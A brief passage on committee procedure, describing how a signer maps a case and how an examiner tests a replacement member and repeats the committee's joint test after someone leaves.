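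Whoever signs for the committee should write a statement about the whole case, including how its parts fit together. When a member leaves, the examiner can use the map to find the parts that only that member understood. The examiner would test the replacement on those parts, and the committee would repeat the joint test, since a new member can change how the others work together.
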